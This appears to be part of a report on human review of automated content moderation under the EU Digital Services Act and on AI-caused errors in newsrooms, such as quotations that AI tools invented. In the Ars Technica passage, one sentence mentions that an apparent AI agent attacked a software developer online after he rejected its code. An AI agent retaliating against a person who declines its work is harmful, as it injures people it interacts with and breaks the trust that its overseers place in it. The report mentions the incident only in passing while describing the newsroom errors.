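The software's mistakes are the most likely reason YouTube's reinstatement rate rose, since the software was now deciding doubtful cases that people used to review. Worse appeal reviewers would have lowered the rate, and YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals.

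The 50 percent covers only the removals that users appealed, which were fewer than 3 percent of the total, so YouTube reinstated at most about 1.5 percent of the videos it had removed. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the rest broke a rule. YouTube had also mostly stopped giving channels penalties ("strikes") for videos that no person had reviewed, so channel owners had less reason to appeal.

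The episode is good evidence that cutting human review increased wrongful removals. But we can't tell from it how much, because people under lockdown that spring also uploaded different videos and had more time to complain.

### What do platforms count as an error?

The standard EU template for moderation reports, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025, includes three measures of how well moderation software performs. Precision is the share of posts the software acted on that broke a rule. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, normally including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught.

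Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms, including these five:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

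Most Facebook posts break no rule, so software that leaves them alone is right almost every time. Facebook can therefore report accuracy that rounds to 100 percent while missing nearly half of the posts that do break a rule.

By the usual definitions, YouTube's figures mean that its software caught about 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking items. Software that removed nothing would have had the same 98.9 percent accuracy. These figures seem to conflict with YouTube's long-standing reports that software is the first to detect most of the videos it removes, so YouTube presumably counted catches much more narrowly here. For adverts, it reported that its software caught almost all rule-breaking items.

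TikTok seems to have used another method. Its recall equals the share of rule-breaking content that its systems handled without human review in the same half-year, which Global Dating Insights also gives as 93.8 percent. If TikTok calculated recall that way, the figure excludes violations that neither software nor people found. TikTok's accuracy also roughly matches a formula that excludes harmless posts correctly left alone, which would explain why its accuracy looks worse than Facebook's.

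The change of format also makes it difficult to compare figures over time. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The fall to 91.8 percent half a year later may be due entirely to a new method of calculation.

The companies also differ in how they decide that a removal was a mistake. TikTok relies on its own later checks, while X's older reports relied on successful complaints. If X still does this, it counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct. In the invented example, a company using this method would report an error rate of 2 percent instead of 10, or 1 percent if its reviewers missed half of the mistakes. Facebook's 96 percent applies to automated moderation in the EU, so it can't be compared directly with Meta's worldwide estimate of more than 90 percent.

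The template requires separate figures for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram supplied them, but X covered only seven languages. TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, which is a poor substitute in countries like Belgium, where people post in Dutch, French and German.

### How platforms label automated decisions

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database. Each record is supposed to show whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these records from eight platforms with the platforms' own reports for the same six months.

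TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions as fully automated, yet their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest's records list almost all the content as found by people and the decisions as only partly automated, but it reported very high levels of full automation.

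Earlier studies, including one by Kaushal and colleagues in 2024, had found the same contradiction at X, Facebook and Instagram. The new template hasn't resolved it. The wording may be part of the problem. A company might call a removal "partly automated" because people wrote the rule and trained the classifier, even if nobody looked at the post. Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions of the three labels.

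Many decisions are missing from the database. X reported 20.9 million actions it took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, but the database contains none of them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions, excluding adverts, and the database has roughly 170,000. X marked almost all of the 218,000 or so entries it does have in the database as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text, although people mostly use X to post text.

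Trujillo and colleagues rated the quality of X's report much higher than that of its database records, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the two. These ratings involve some judgement, and the researchers did not examine whether the moderation decisions were right.

Unreliable labels still make errors harder to study. If Meta reliably marked which decisions software made alone, it could publish separate success rates for appeals against software decisions and human ones. Without such labels, nobody outside the company can compare the two.

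### HateAid's test with 301 illegal posts

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested five platforms for its paper *Rights without reach*. It reported 301 posts and comments to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025. Lawyers first reviewed each item, and HateAid kept only material that was very likely illegal, such as incitement to hatred, insults and defamation. When platforms refused to act, it filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to out-of-court dispute bodies.

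After all of this, the platforms had removed 57 percent of the material. YouTube removed the least, at 32 percent, and X the most, at 74 percent before any dispute proceedings.

The share of HateAid's complaints that succeeded fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025. Lawyers had judged all of the material illegal, so if they were right, the fall means that the people or software handling complaints were missing more mistakes, not that the platforms' first decisions had improved. On Facebook, the success rate fell from 37.5 to 6 percent while answers arrived much faster. The posts differed between the two years and the numbers for each platform are small, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

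HateAid also recorded how long each decision took. In 2024, TikTok decided 62 percent of the reports it processed, and 76 percent of the complaints, in exactly 30 minutes. In 2025 it did so for 36 percent of reports. Other decisions took exact multiples of half an hour, such as one day, seven hours and 30 minutes. TikTok never told HateAid that it had used automation, although Article 16(6) requires platforms to disclose this.

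People don't finish their work at exact half-hour intervals, so software almost certainly controlled when TikTok answered. It probably made many of the decisions too, but the timing alone can't prove that, because a timer could have held back a moderator's decision until the half hour was up. TikTok says that software first checks reported content against the company's rules and, if it finds no violation, a person checks whether the content is illegal. HateAid replies that this doesn't excuse the missing disclosure.

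The timing of complaints matters more than the timing of reports, because Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. An auditor could investigate HateAid's finding by asking TikTok for records of who opened each complaint and when.

The evidence against X is weaker. X decided 30 percent of reports in under ten minutes and 9 percent in under five, though it says people oversee all reports and complaints. A moderator can judge a one-line insult in seconds, so a quick answer doesn't prove that software made the decision. But to answer this quickly with human reviewers, X would need moderators with almost no backlog. X also removed more illegal material than any other platform, so its fast decisions weren't necessarily bad.

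By contrast, Facebook answered only 14 percent of reports within an hour and Instagram 5 percent. HateAid takes this as a sign that people reviewed the reports. If so, human reviewers also left a lot of illegal material online.

TikTok did particularly badly on "algospeak", in which users disguise abuse with emojis or unusual characters to get past filters. In 2024, it left 71 percent of HateAid's reports of such content undecided for at least three months, although people could easily understand the abuse.

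HateAid points out that its sample isn't representative. It looked for only one kind of mistake, illegal material that stays online, so a platform that deleted everything reported would have scored perfectly. A complete test would also include lawful posts that resemble illegal ones, such as a journalist's post quoting a threat.

### Ten thousand decisions from Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the out-of-court bodies that users can turn to under Article 21 of the DSA. It checks whether platforms followed their own policies, not whether a post was legal. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, after an average of 65 days.

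In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72 percent, the Centre never reviewed the content because the platform hadn't sent it. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. In the other 2,907 cases, the Centre examined the content, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59 percent) and upholding it in 1,193. Users won 88 percent of all cases with the defaults included, but the Centre issues defaults without judging whether the platform made a mistake.

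| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A refusal to remove reported content | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Suspended users got the worst service. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension, but Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes claim they can't find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. The 35 percent overturn rate for accounts may be misleading, because the few cases with evidence could differ from the thousands without it.

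Selection also affects the 63 percent overturn rate for content that platforms left online. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, about half. They know the rules and presumably chose strong examples. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 68 percent of their cases, including 84 percent of those from the Slovak group digiQ. These results show that platforms leave up a lot of hate speech that breaks their own rules, but they don't show what share of reported hate speech platforms misjudge.

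Some platforms have become more cooperative. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025 and overlaps with the second report, criticised platforms for withholding content. YouTube had sent none, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since agreed to share data but still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments. The press widely repeated the first report's finding that users had won more than three-quarters of decisions, but RTÉ explained that about two-thirds of those wins were defaults.

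The Centre's funding could raise doubts about its independence from Meta. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes that the Centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Its decisions show no obvious favouritism, since it overturned 71 percent of Instagram's refusals to remove content, a higher share than for any other platform. Dispute bodies could also be tempted to favour users, because platforms pay for the proceedings and users may prefer a body that often rules for them.

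### Do platforms obey dispute bodies?

How often platforms carry out these non-binding decisions varies widely. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three hate speech organisations, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The true number may be higher, because the centre doesn't receive consistent information on compliance.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks compliance more closely. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports its results for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them benefit if the system grows. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' conclusion in nearly 90 percent of cases, and Meta's did in about 13 percent. Both rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with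 the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time with TikTok, 53 percent with LinkedIn and under 7 percent with Meta.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of completed proceedings, or 72.1 percent of those in which it examined the substance. Another 35.8 percent of completed cases ended earlier because the platform reversed its decision after hearing the user's explanation. Eder and colleagues see this as a quick way to settle disputes. The reversals also suggest that platforms had paid little attention to some internal complaints, since a second look was enough to change the result.

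Some of the dispute bodies also work badly. In HateAid's 50 cases, the Maltese body ADROIT decided none of the 11 it received, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14. Another body, User Rights, gave detailed reasons and confirmed that the content was illegal in every case it closed, and platforms removed 73 percent of that content.

Even users who win their appeals can wait months. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

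## What do failures and outside checks show about newsroom review?

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms pay for independent audits, but EU law does not require this of news publishers. Publishers can volunteer for certification, but certifiers check whether a newsroom has procedures, not how many errors get past them. Most of what outsiders know about newsroom review therefore comes from mistakes that became public and from a study of AI text in American newspapers.

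### What certifiers check

Reporters Without Borders proposed the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), a voluntary standard for newsrooms. About 130 experts from the media, regulators and technology platforms developed it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. According to the JTI, more than 2,600 news organisations in 135 countries now use the standard, and over 900 have published their self-assessments. After publishing, a newsroom can choose to have an outside audit.

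According to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ*, the news organisation pays the auditor. A certificate lasts two years, during which the auditor repeats some or all of the checks. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) published the initiative's text as *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), with a notice that it should not be treated as an official CEN standard.

Clause 10.6 of the Journalism Trust Initiative standard requires news organisations to indicate clearly any news that software has generated "wholly or partly". The clause is stricter than the AI Act because it makes no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, but it doesn't require anyone to read the text. Clause 10.1 requires a systematic process for accuracy, which "may include" verification and editorial oversight, and clause 10.2 requires the newsroom to review periodically whether its processes work. An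 auditor could use clause 10.2 to ask how many AI errors the editors catch, though the clause doesn't require the newsroom to measure this.

The JTI evaluates a newsroom's processes rather than individual articles, so it shares the main weakness of the DSA audits. An auditor can confirm that a newspaper requires reporters to check every quotation against a recording and still not discover that half the reporters skip the check on busy days.

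This weakness matters for the European Media Freedom Act, whose preamble mentions the JTI. The Act requires outlets to make a declaration on human review, but JTI certification only loosely supports that declaration because the standard's rule on AI-generated news is about labels.

In April 2026 the Alliance for Audited Media (2026), an American nonprofit that checks media companies' data and processes, opened its Ethical AI Certification to all its publisher members. The Alliance evaluates publishers in eight areas, including governance, transparency, bias and privacy, and advises them on their policies and oversight. Those that pass can put a seal on their websites and in the material they send advertisers. The announcement describes no test of published articles, so the seal is not evidence that anyone has measured a publisher's accuracy.

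### False quotations from research tools

On 13 February 2026, the American technology website Ars Technica published an article with quotations that its source had never said or written. The source, volunteer software developer Scott Shambaugh, had blogged about an apparent AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, was working from bed with a fever when he tried to extract exact quotations from the blog with an experimental AI tool. According to Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the tool didn't work, so Edwards turned to ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase instead of Shambaugh's words.

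Ars Technica's rule allowed AI-generated material only if staff labelled it and used it as a demonstration. The other author, Kyle Orland, said he had followed the rule to the best of his knowledge, and Edwards said Orland had no part in the error. But Orland or an editor could have caught the error by searching the public blog for the quoted sentences. Shambaugh himself objected in an update to his blog.

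404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. The later date is probably that of the editor's note, because 404 Media found the article gone before the note appeared. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says the site reviewed recent work and found no further problems. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a published audit, but the note doesn't say how many articles staff reviewed or whether they checked the quotations against their sources.

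The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. Its Canada bureau chief used an AI tool to find the latest public remarks by Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and a summary of his views that looked like a transcript. On 14 April the Times quoted the summary as his words. In the false quotation, Poilievre called politicians who had changed parties "turncoats" and told them to resign that night and stand for election again. The AI had changed both his tone and his proposal. The corrected article quotes an April speech in which he said that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. Willison (2026) reproduces the editors' note, which confirms that he did not call them turncoats in that speech.

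According to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the newspaper's policy requires any use of generative AI to start from facts its journalists have vetted, and editors must review the result. This works when a reporter asks AI to summarise her own notes, but works badly when she uses it to search for facts that nobody has vetted yet. The reporter or an editor could still have watched the video.

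On 15 April a reader replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky, saying she had gone through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication, and explained the delay by saying the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

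Peter Vandermeersch had more warning and took longer to act. He ran Mediahuis's Irish business until October 2025, then became the publisher's fellow for journalism and society. In his newsletter, he attributed false quotations to several media commentators, and the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph republished some of the newsletter pieces. The quotations came from summaries and answers by ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote*. Mediahuis's guidelines required journalists to make sure direct quotations "represent the actual words spoken" and to correct mistakes promptly.

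The Dutch newspaper NRC, which Mediahuis owns and Vandermeersch once edited, exposed the quotations. It asked Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, whether she had called "immersive understanding" the next frontier of journalism, and she said she certainly hoped not. The editors in Dublin and Belfast could have asked her the same question. They may have found it awkward to check the work of a man who had been their chief executive a few months earlier. Vandermeersch admitted that he had known for months about problems with some of the quotations, but he did nothing until NRC published its story.

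The Irish Times notes that he did not make clear whether the AI tools presented invented sentences as direct speech or he put quotation marks around their summaries himself. Comparing the quotations with their sources would have caught either mistake, but the distinction matters because the second would have been the journalist's own.

At Ars Technica and the Times, AI caused the errors during research. Edwards said that he and Orland wrote their article themselves, so a ban on AI drafts wouldn't have prevented the errors, nor would a label for AI-written articles have warned readers. To prevent such errors, an editor could ask for a link or a recording with every direct quotation and open it before publication.

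### A fake columnist and an error that reviewers missed

On 7 April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, published an opinion column by an author who didn't exist. The site expected contributors to submit their own words and verifiable information, but was still writing its formal AI policy. The opinion editor saw nothing unusual in the column, but became suspicious when the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name, according to the site's *Editor's note*.

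He then checked the author's social media links, which were all dead or nonexistent. He also contacted an editor connected with a company on the author's résumé, and that editor had already realized the same person was a fraud. The author's photograph was also AI-generated. These checks could have exposed the author before publication, but nobody had made them. The editor's note doesn't give the date he discovered the fraud, so it isn't clear how long the column stayed online.

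At the Sacramento Bee, a Californian newspaper, reviewers did read the text but missed the mistake. The paper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences. McClatchy tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the tool produced an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that the reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires.

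The newspaper removed the sentence shortly after publication but didn't publish a correction, which Setty calls an apparent violation of company policy. McClatchy, however, says its journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

If Setty is right, knowing a story well isn't enough to make a reporter a reliable reviewer. The journalists in Norway also check AI summaries of their own stories, which takes them a minute or two, but AI is less likely to mix up witnesses in a three-line summary. Setty suggests that the tool created extra work because reporters have to look for mistakes they would never have made.

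### Did editors check only the prose?

Nobody at Ars Technica, the Times or the two Mediahuis newspapers compared the false quotations with their sources carefully enough to catch them. The public accounts don't show whether editors checked any facts or only polished the prose. The editors may have checked names, dates and figures but trusted the quotations. Editors commonly trust reporters on quotations, which was reasonable when a false quotation usually meant that a reporter had misheard or lied.

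The error in the Mississippi column concerned a person's identity rather than a quotation. The same was true of many articles that relied on a supposed art therapist called Eleni Nicolaou. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that outlets including Forbes and Tom's Guide quoted her more than 30 times in a few months, although her practice had no trace online. Each of the editors could have searched for the practice, but many probably assumed that the service through which journalists found her had already checked.

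Some failures were cruder. Tobitt describes an April 2026 article on the website Space Daily whose first sentence was AI output about having its sources and going on to write the article. Anyone who read that sentence before publication would have noticed. In September, while a reporter was on her honeymoon, the news site Cleveland.com published an article under her name that she had neither written nor reviewed. The site later replaced her byline with that of a desk that uses AI tools and says staff review the results.

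In most of these cases, the editors looked at a finished text, while the evidence of the mistake was in a blog, a video or a search for the author's name. The Sacramento Bee is the exception, because its reviewers knew the underlying reporting and still missed the error. The narrower explanation, that editors checked only the prose, fits the three cases of false quotations reasonably well but fits the others badly.

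### Were outsiders the ones who found the errors?

The misquoted developer found the error at Ars Technica, and a reader seems to have been the first to question the quotation in the Times. NRC is harder to classify because it was outside the Irish newsrooms but belongs to the same company. At the Mississippi Free Press, the editor who had accepted the column discovered the fraud himself. At the Sacramento Bee, an editor may have noticed the unclear line, since McClatchy credits one with the change.

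Published scandals also make editors look worse than they are, because an error that an editor catches before publication rarely becomes news. After the Mississippi editor discovered the first fake author, he found a batch of unpublished AI-generated columns by others. He also pulled three columns the site had planned to run. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes how Jacob Furedi, who edits the newsletter Dispatch, received a pitch from a supposed author named Margaux Blanchard about a secretive training ground for death investigators in a former Colorado mining town. He grew suspicious when he looked into it. Wired had already published a story under Blanchard's name.

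Another weakness of relying on outsiders is that they can only find errors they are able to check. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and anyone could search Poilievre's speeches. The witnesses in the Sacramento Bee's article were anonymous, so hardly any reader could have noticed that a sentence mixed them up. Errors about private conversations, leaked documents and people who don't read the newspaper are the least likely to be discovered, and only the newsroom can check most of those.

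An outsider's warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Ars Technica removed its article within two days. The Times took 16 days to act after the reader sent her question to the reporter's social media account. The JTI standard requires a clear process for the public to report errors, but a newsroom also needs someone to pass on warnings that arrive elsewhere.

### Why a list of scandals gives no error rate

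Nobody can use the number of scandals to calculate how often AI-assisted articles contain errors, because the total numbers of errors and articles are both unknown. Suppose newspapers report 40 cases in a year. There were 80 errors if outsiders notice half of them, but 20,000 if they notice one in 500. Those errors might have occurred in 100,000 AI-assisted articles or in ten million. Famous newspapers probably also appear among the reported cases more often than local ones, because more people read and distrust them.

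The lists also mix different kinds of case. Tobitt includes a Financial Times column that a Harvard professor condensed with AI, against the newspaper's rules, although nobody alleged that it contained a false statement. She also includes a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who said "of course I used AI". The newspaper defended him on the grounds that the opinion was really his. By contrast, Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, withdrew an article in September because it couldn't resolve doubts about the contributor's identity. The case resembles the Mississippi one, but those doubts don't establish that AI wrote the article.

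### AI text in 1,528 American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a study led by University of Maryland researchers, avoids part of this problem because it started with articles rather than scandals. The researchers took 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025 and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, a total of 9.1 percent.

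| Articles published in summer 2025 | Share labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All articles in the main sample | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with smaller print circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in three leading national newspapers | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the same three newspapers | 4.6% |

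The high average for smaller newspapers comes from a minority of them. At half of those with known circulation, fewer than 3 percent of articles were flagged. At the three national newspapers, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, most of the opinion writers whose work was flagged were guests. Newsrooms have less control over guests than over staff, as the columns in the Financial Times and the Mississippi Free Press also show.

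False alarms can't explain most of these results. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a rate of about 0.1 percent. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 articles in the main sample, but it flagged 17,059. A second detector, GPTZero, matched Pangram's label for 98 percent of a sample labelled human-written, but for only 78 percent of a sample labelled AI-generated. Several of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so they have an interest in the detector's reputation, although they also published the disagreement.

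Newspapers almost never told readers they used AI. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and 7 disclosed AI use. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed its use and 2 had one that banned it. The researchers also followed ten reporters whose recent work the detector had repeatedly flagged. The share of their articles with detected AI text rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40 percent in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed using AI.

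A detector can't show whether anyone reviewed an article. If an editor spends an hour checking every fact in an AI draft and changes three numbers, Pangram will score the text almost the same as a draft that nobody read. Under the AI Act, only the reviewed article could appear without a label in the EU. A regulator could therefore use a detector to decide which publishers to question, but not to prove that a publisher unlawfully omitted a label.

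Detectors also miss AI that journalists use for research. A detector would probably have labelled the Ars Technica and Times articles human-written, despite their false quotations, if people wrote the rest of the text. A reporter can also accurately quote a statement that the source wrote with AI. When the researchers ran Pangram on the longer quotations in human-written articles, it flagged at least one quotation in about 3 percent of those articles.

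### Forty-one articles against five

The Maryland study also found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles, compared with 5 of 100 that Pangram had labelled human-written. With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 51 percent for the AI-generated articles and from 2 to 11 percent for the others. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap.

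Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. One article reported that 52 percent of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure was 19 percent. Another, about a newspaper's own history, said the paper printed five days a week when it printed only two, which any employee who read the sentence attentively should have noticed. In a third, most of the quotations from a public meeting weren't in the transcript, the same kind of error as at Ars Technica and the Times.

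The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups may have come from different newspapers and covered different subjects. Newspapers that rely heavily on AI may also have fewer editors, and their human-written articles might contain more errors than average. One outlet in the larger sample, the Argonaut, published only AI-generated articles under invented reporters' names, so its results aren't evidence about AI in an ordinary newsroom. The study also doesn't establish how many of the 41 articles an editor had reviewed.

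Even so, the result suggests that scandals reveal very few of the errors. If the 100 articles were typical of the roughly 9,800 that Pangram labelled AI-generated, about 4,000 articles containing a false claim appeared in one country in three months. Most of these claims were probably less serious than a fabricated quotation from a party leader, and hardly any became news.

Publishers could produce better evidence. The Norwegian newsrooms have estimated how often journalists need to fix AI text, but those estimates don't compare errors in published articles. A newspaper could assign similar stories at random to reporters with and without AI help, then have people who don't know which articles used AI check every claim against its source. If 5 percent of the ordinary articles and 10 percent of the AI-assisted ones contained an error, the newspaper would need about 435 of each to have a good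 chance of detecting the difference. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day could collect them in a week, though checking them would take much longer.

Counting published corrections would be easier but much less reliable. A newspaper corrects only the errors that someone reports and the paper accepts, so a newsroom that ignores its readers would look more accurate than one that listens to them. The count would also miss cases like that of the Sacramento Bee, which changed its sentence without publishing a correction.

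## Who answers when human review fails?

The company is usually legally responsible. EU regulators fine platforms, not moderators, and a person defamed by an AI-written article can normally sue the newspaper. Inside the company, the consequences often fall on more junior staff. An employer can dismiss the reporter who missed a mistake without asking who chose the software or decided how much she had to check.

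### When a platform loses its immunity

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a platform from liability for illegal user posts it doesn't know about, and the platform keeps that protection if it acts promptly after finding out. A user's report gives the platform that knowledge if a careful reader could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the post is illegal.

Suppose a woman reports a post that gives her address and urges people to burn down her house, and a moderator clears it after five seconds. The platform now knows about the post, so she can argue that it has lost its immunity. A court would still have to find the platform liable under national law, but the platform couldn't avoid liability by blaming the moderator, who was acting on its behalf.

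A platform that makes reporting difficult benefits from this rule, because it learns about fewer illegal posts and so keeps its immunity more often. The DSA separately requires platforms to offer easy reporting tools, which partly offsets this advantage. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects a platform even after someone has told it about a defamatory post.

Immunity is irrelevant when a platform deletes a lawful post by mistake. The user can sue for breach of contract, or seek compensation under Article 54 of the DSA for losses caused by the platform's breach of that law. Suing might be worthwhile for a shop that lost its account for a month, but is unlikely to be for someone who lost one comment.

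### The case over Meta's forms

The European Commission can demand information from very large platforms, inspect their offices and make their promises legally binding. It can also fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

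In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal. It objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Slaughter and May noted that people who appealed couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Whoever handled the appeal presumably saw little more than the original post. Meta denied breaking the law.

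On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them binding, giving Meta four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of supplying a legal explanation. Meta will also drop prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

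The text box could change platforms' decisions. In proceedings at the dispute body User Rights, platforms often reversed their decisions once they had heard the user's explanation. But the box will only help if someone who has enough time and knows the user's language reads the explanation, and the announced commitments don't cover that.

Meta paid no fine, and the Commission never reached a final decision on whether the company had broken the law. In Washington Hispanic's *Meta facilitará las denuncias de contenido ilegal*, a spokesperson welcomed the closure and said the company had offered such tools for years. The Commission can still fine Meta if it breaks the commitments. Users will probably get better forms sooner than they would have after years in court, though the settlement still came 31 months after the proceedings opened. It leaves other platforms without a ruling on what a proper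 appeal requires.

Three days later, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about fraudulent adverts, partly because it gave users inadequate tools to report them. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million such adverts in the past year.

### Has poor human review led to a fine?

No platform has yet been fined under the DSA for reviewing users' posts or complaints badly, although one fine was based partly on an online shop's shortage of reviewers. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, by early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

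The AliExpress decision, from July 2026, comes closest. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, AliExpress had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products, and it overestimated how well its systems removed them. It also had too few people to check whether sellers had put goods in the right category and to carry out the brand checks meant to stop counterfeits. Many illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them.

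Press accounts differ slightly on the main staffing failure. Pala (2026), in *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products*, writes that AliExpress did not allocate enough human moderators, whereas The Brussels Times describes a failure to assess whether it had enough. A company with enough moderators could still commit the second failure. The fine also covered other failures, including how AliExpress recommended illegal goods, so the total doesn't show how much of the penalty was for staffing. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, and it plans to appeal.

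The decision could still matter for social media, because every very large platform has to assess and reduce its risks. For example, the Commission could ask Meta whether, before replacing so many reviewers with language models, it had checked that enough would remain. A failure would be harder to prove than with an unsafe toy, which a laboratory can test, because experts may disagree about whether a post is harassment.

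The X decision also involved human review, but of applications for the "verified" status that X sold to subscribers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The Commission thought this was too short to verify anyone's identity. It fined X over the misleading badge and over barriers to advertising records and research data, not over moderation. Still, the Commission looked at how long people spent on each case, which auditors of complaint handling have mostly failed to do.

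The X decision also shows that responsibility can extend to a company's owners. The Commission addressed it to X's European company, two parent companies and Elon Musk, as the controlling shareholder. Fabbri explains that the Commission treated them as one economic unit, an approach it borrowed from competition law. Moderators and the managers who set their quotas owe nothing under the decision.

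### What a publisher can owe

A newspaper has no hosting immunity for its own articles. In most countries a person whose reputation an article damages can sue the publisher, and often the author and editor as well. It makes little difference that software wrote the false sentence. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information website liable after its software wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register. The operator argued that no person had been involved, but it was responsible because it had chosen to publish automatically.

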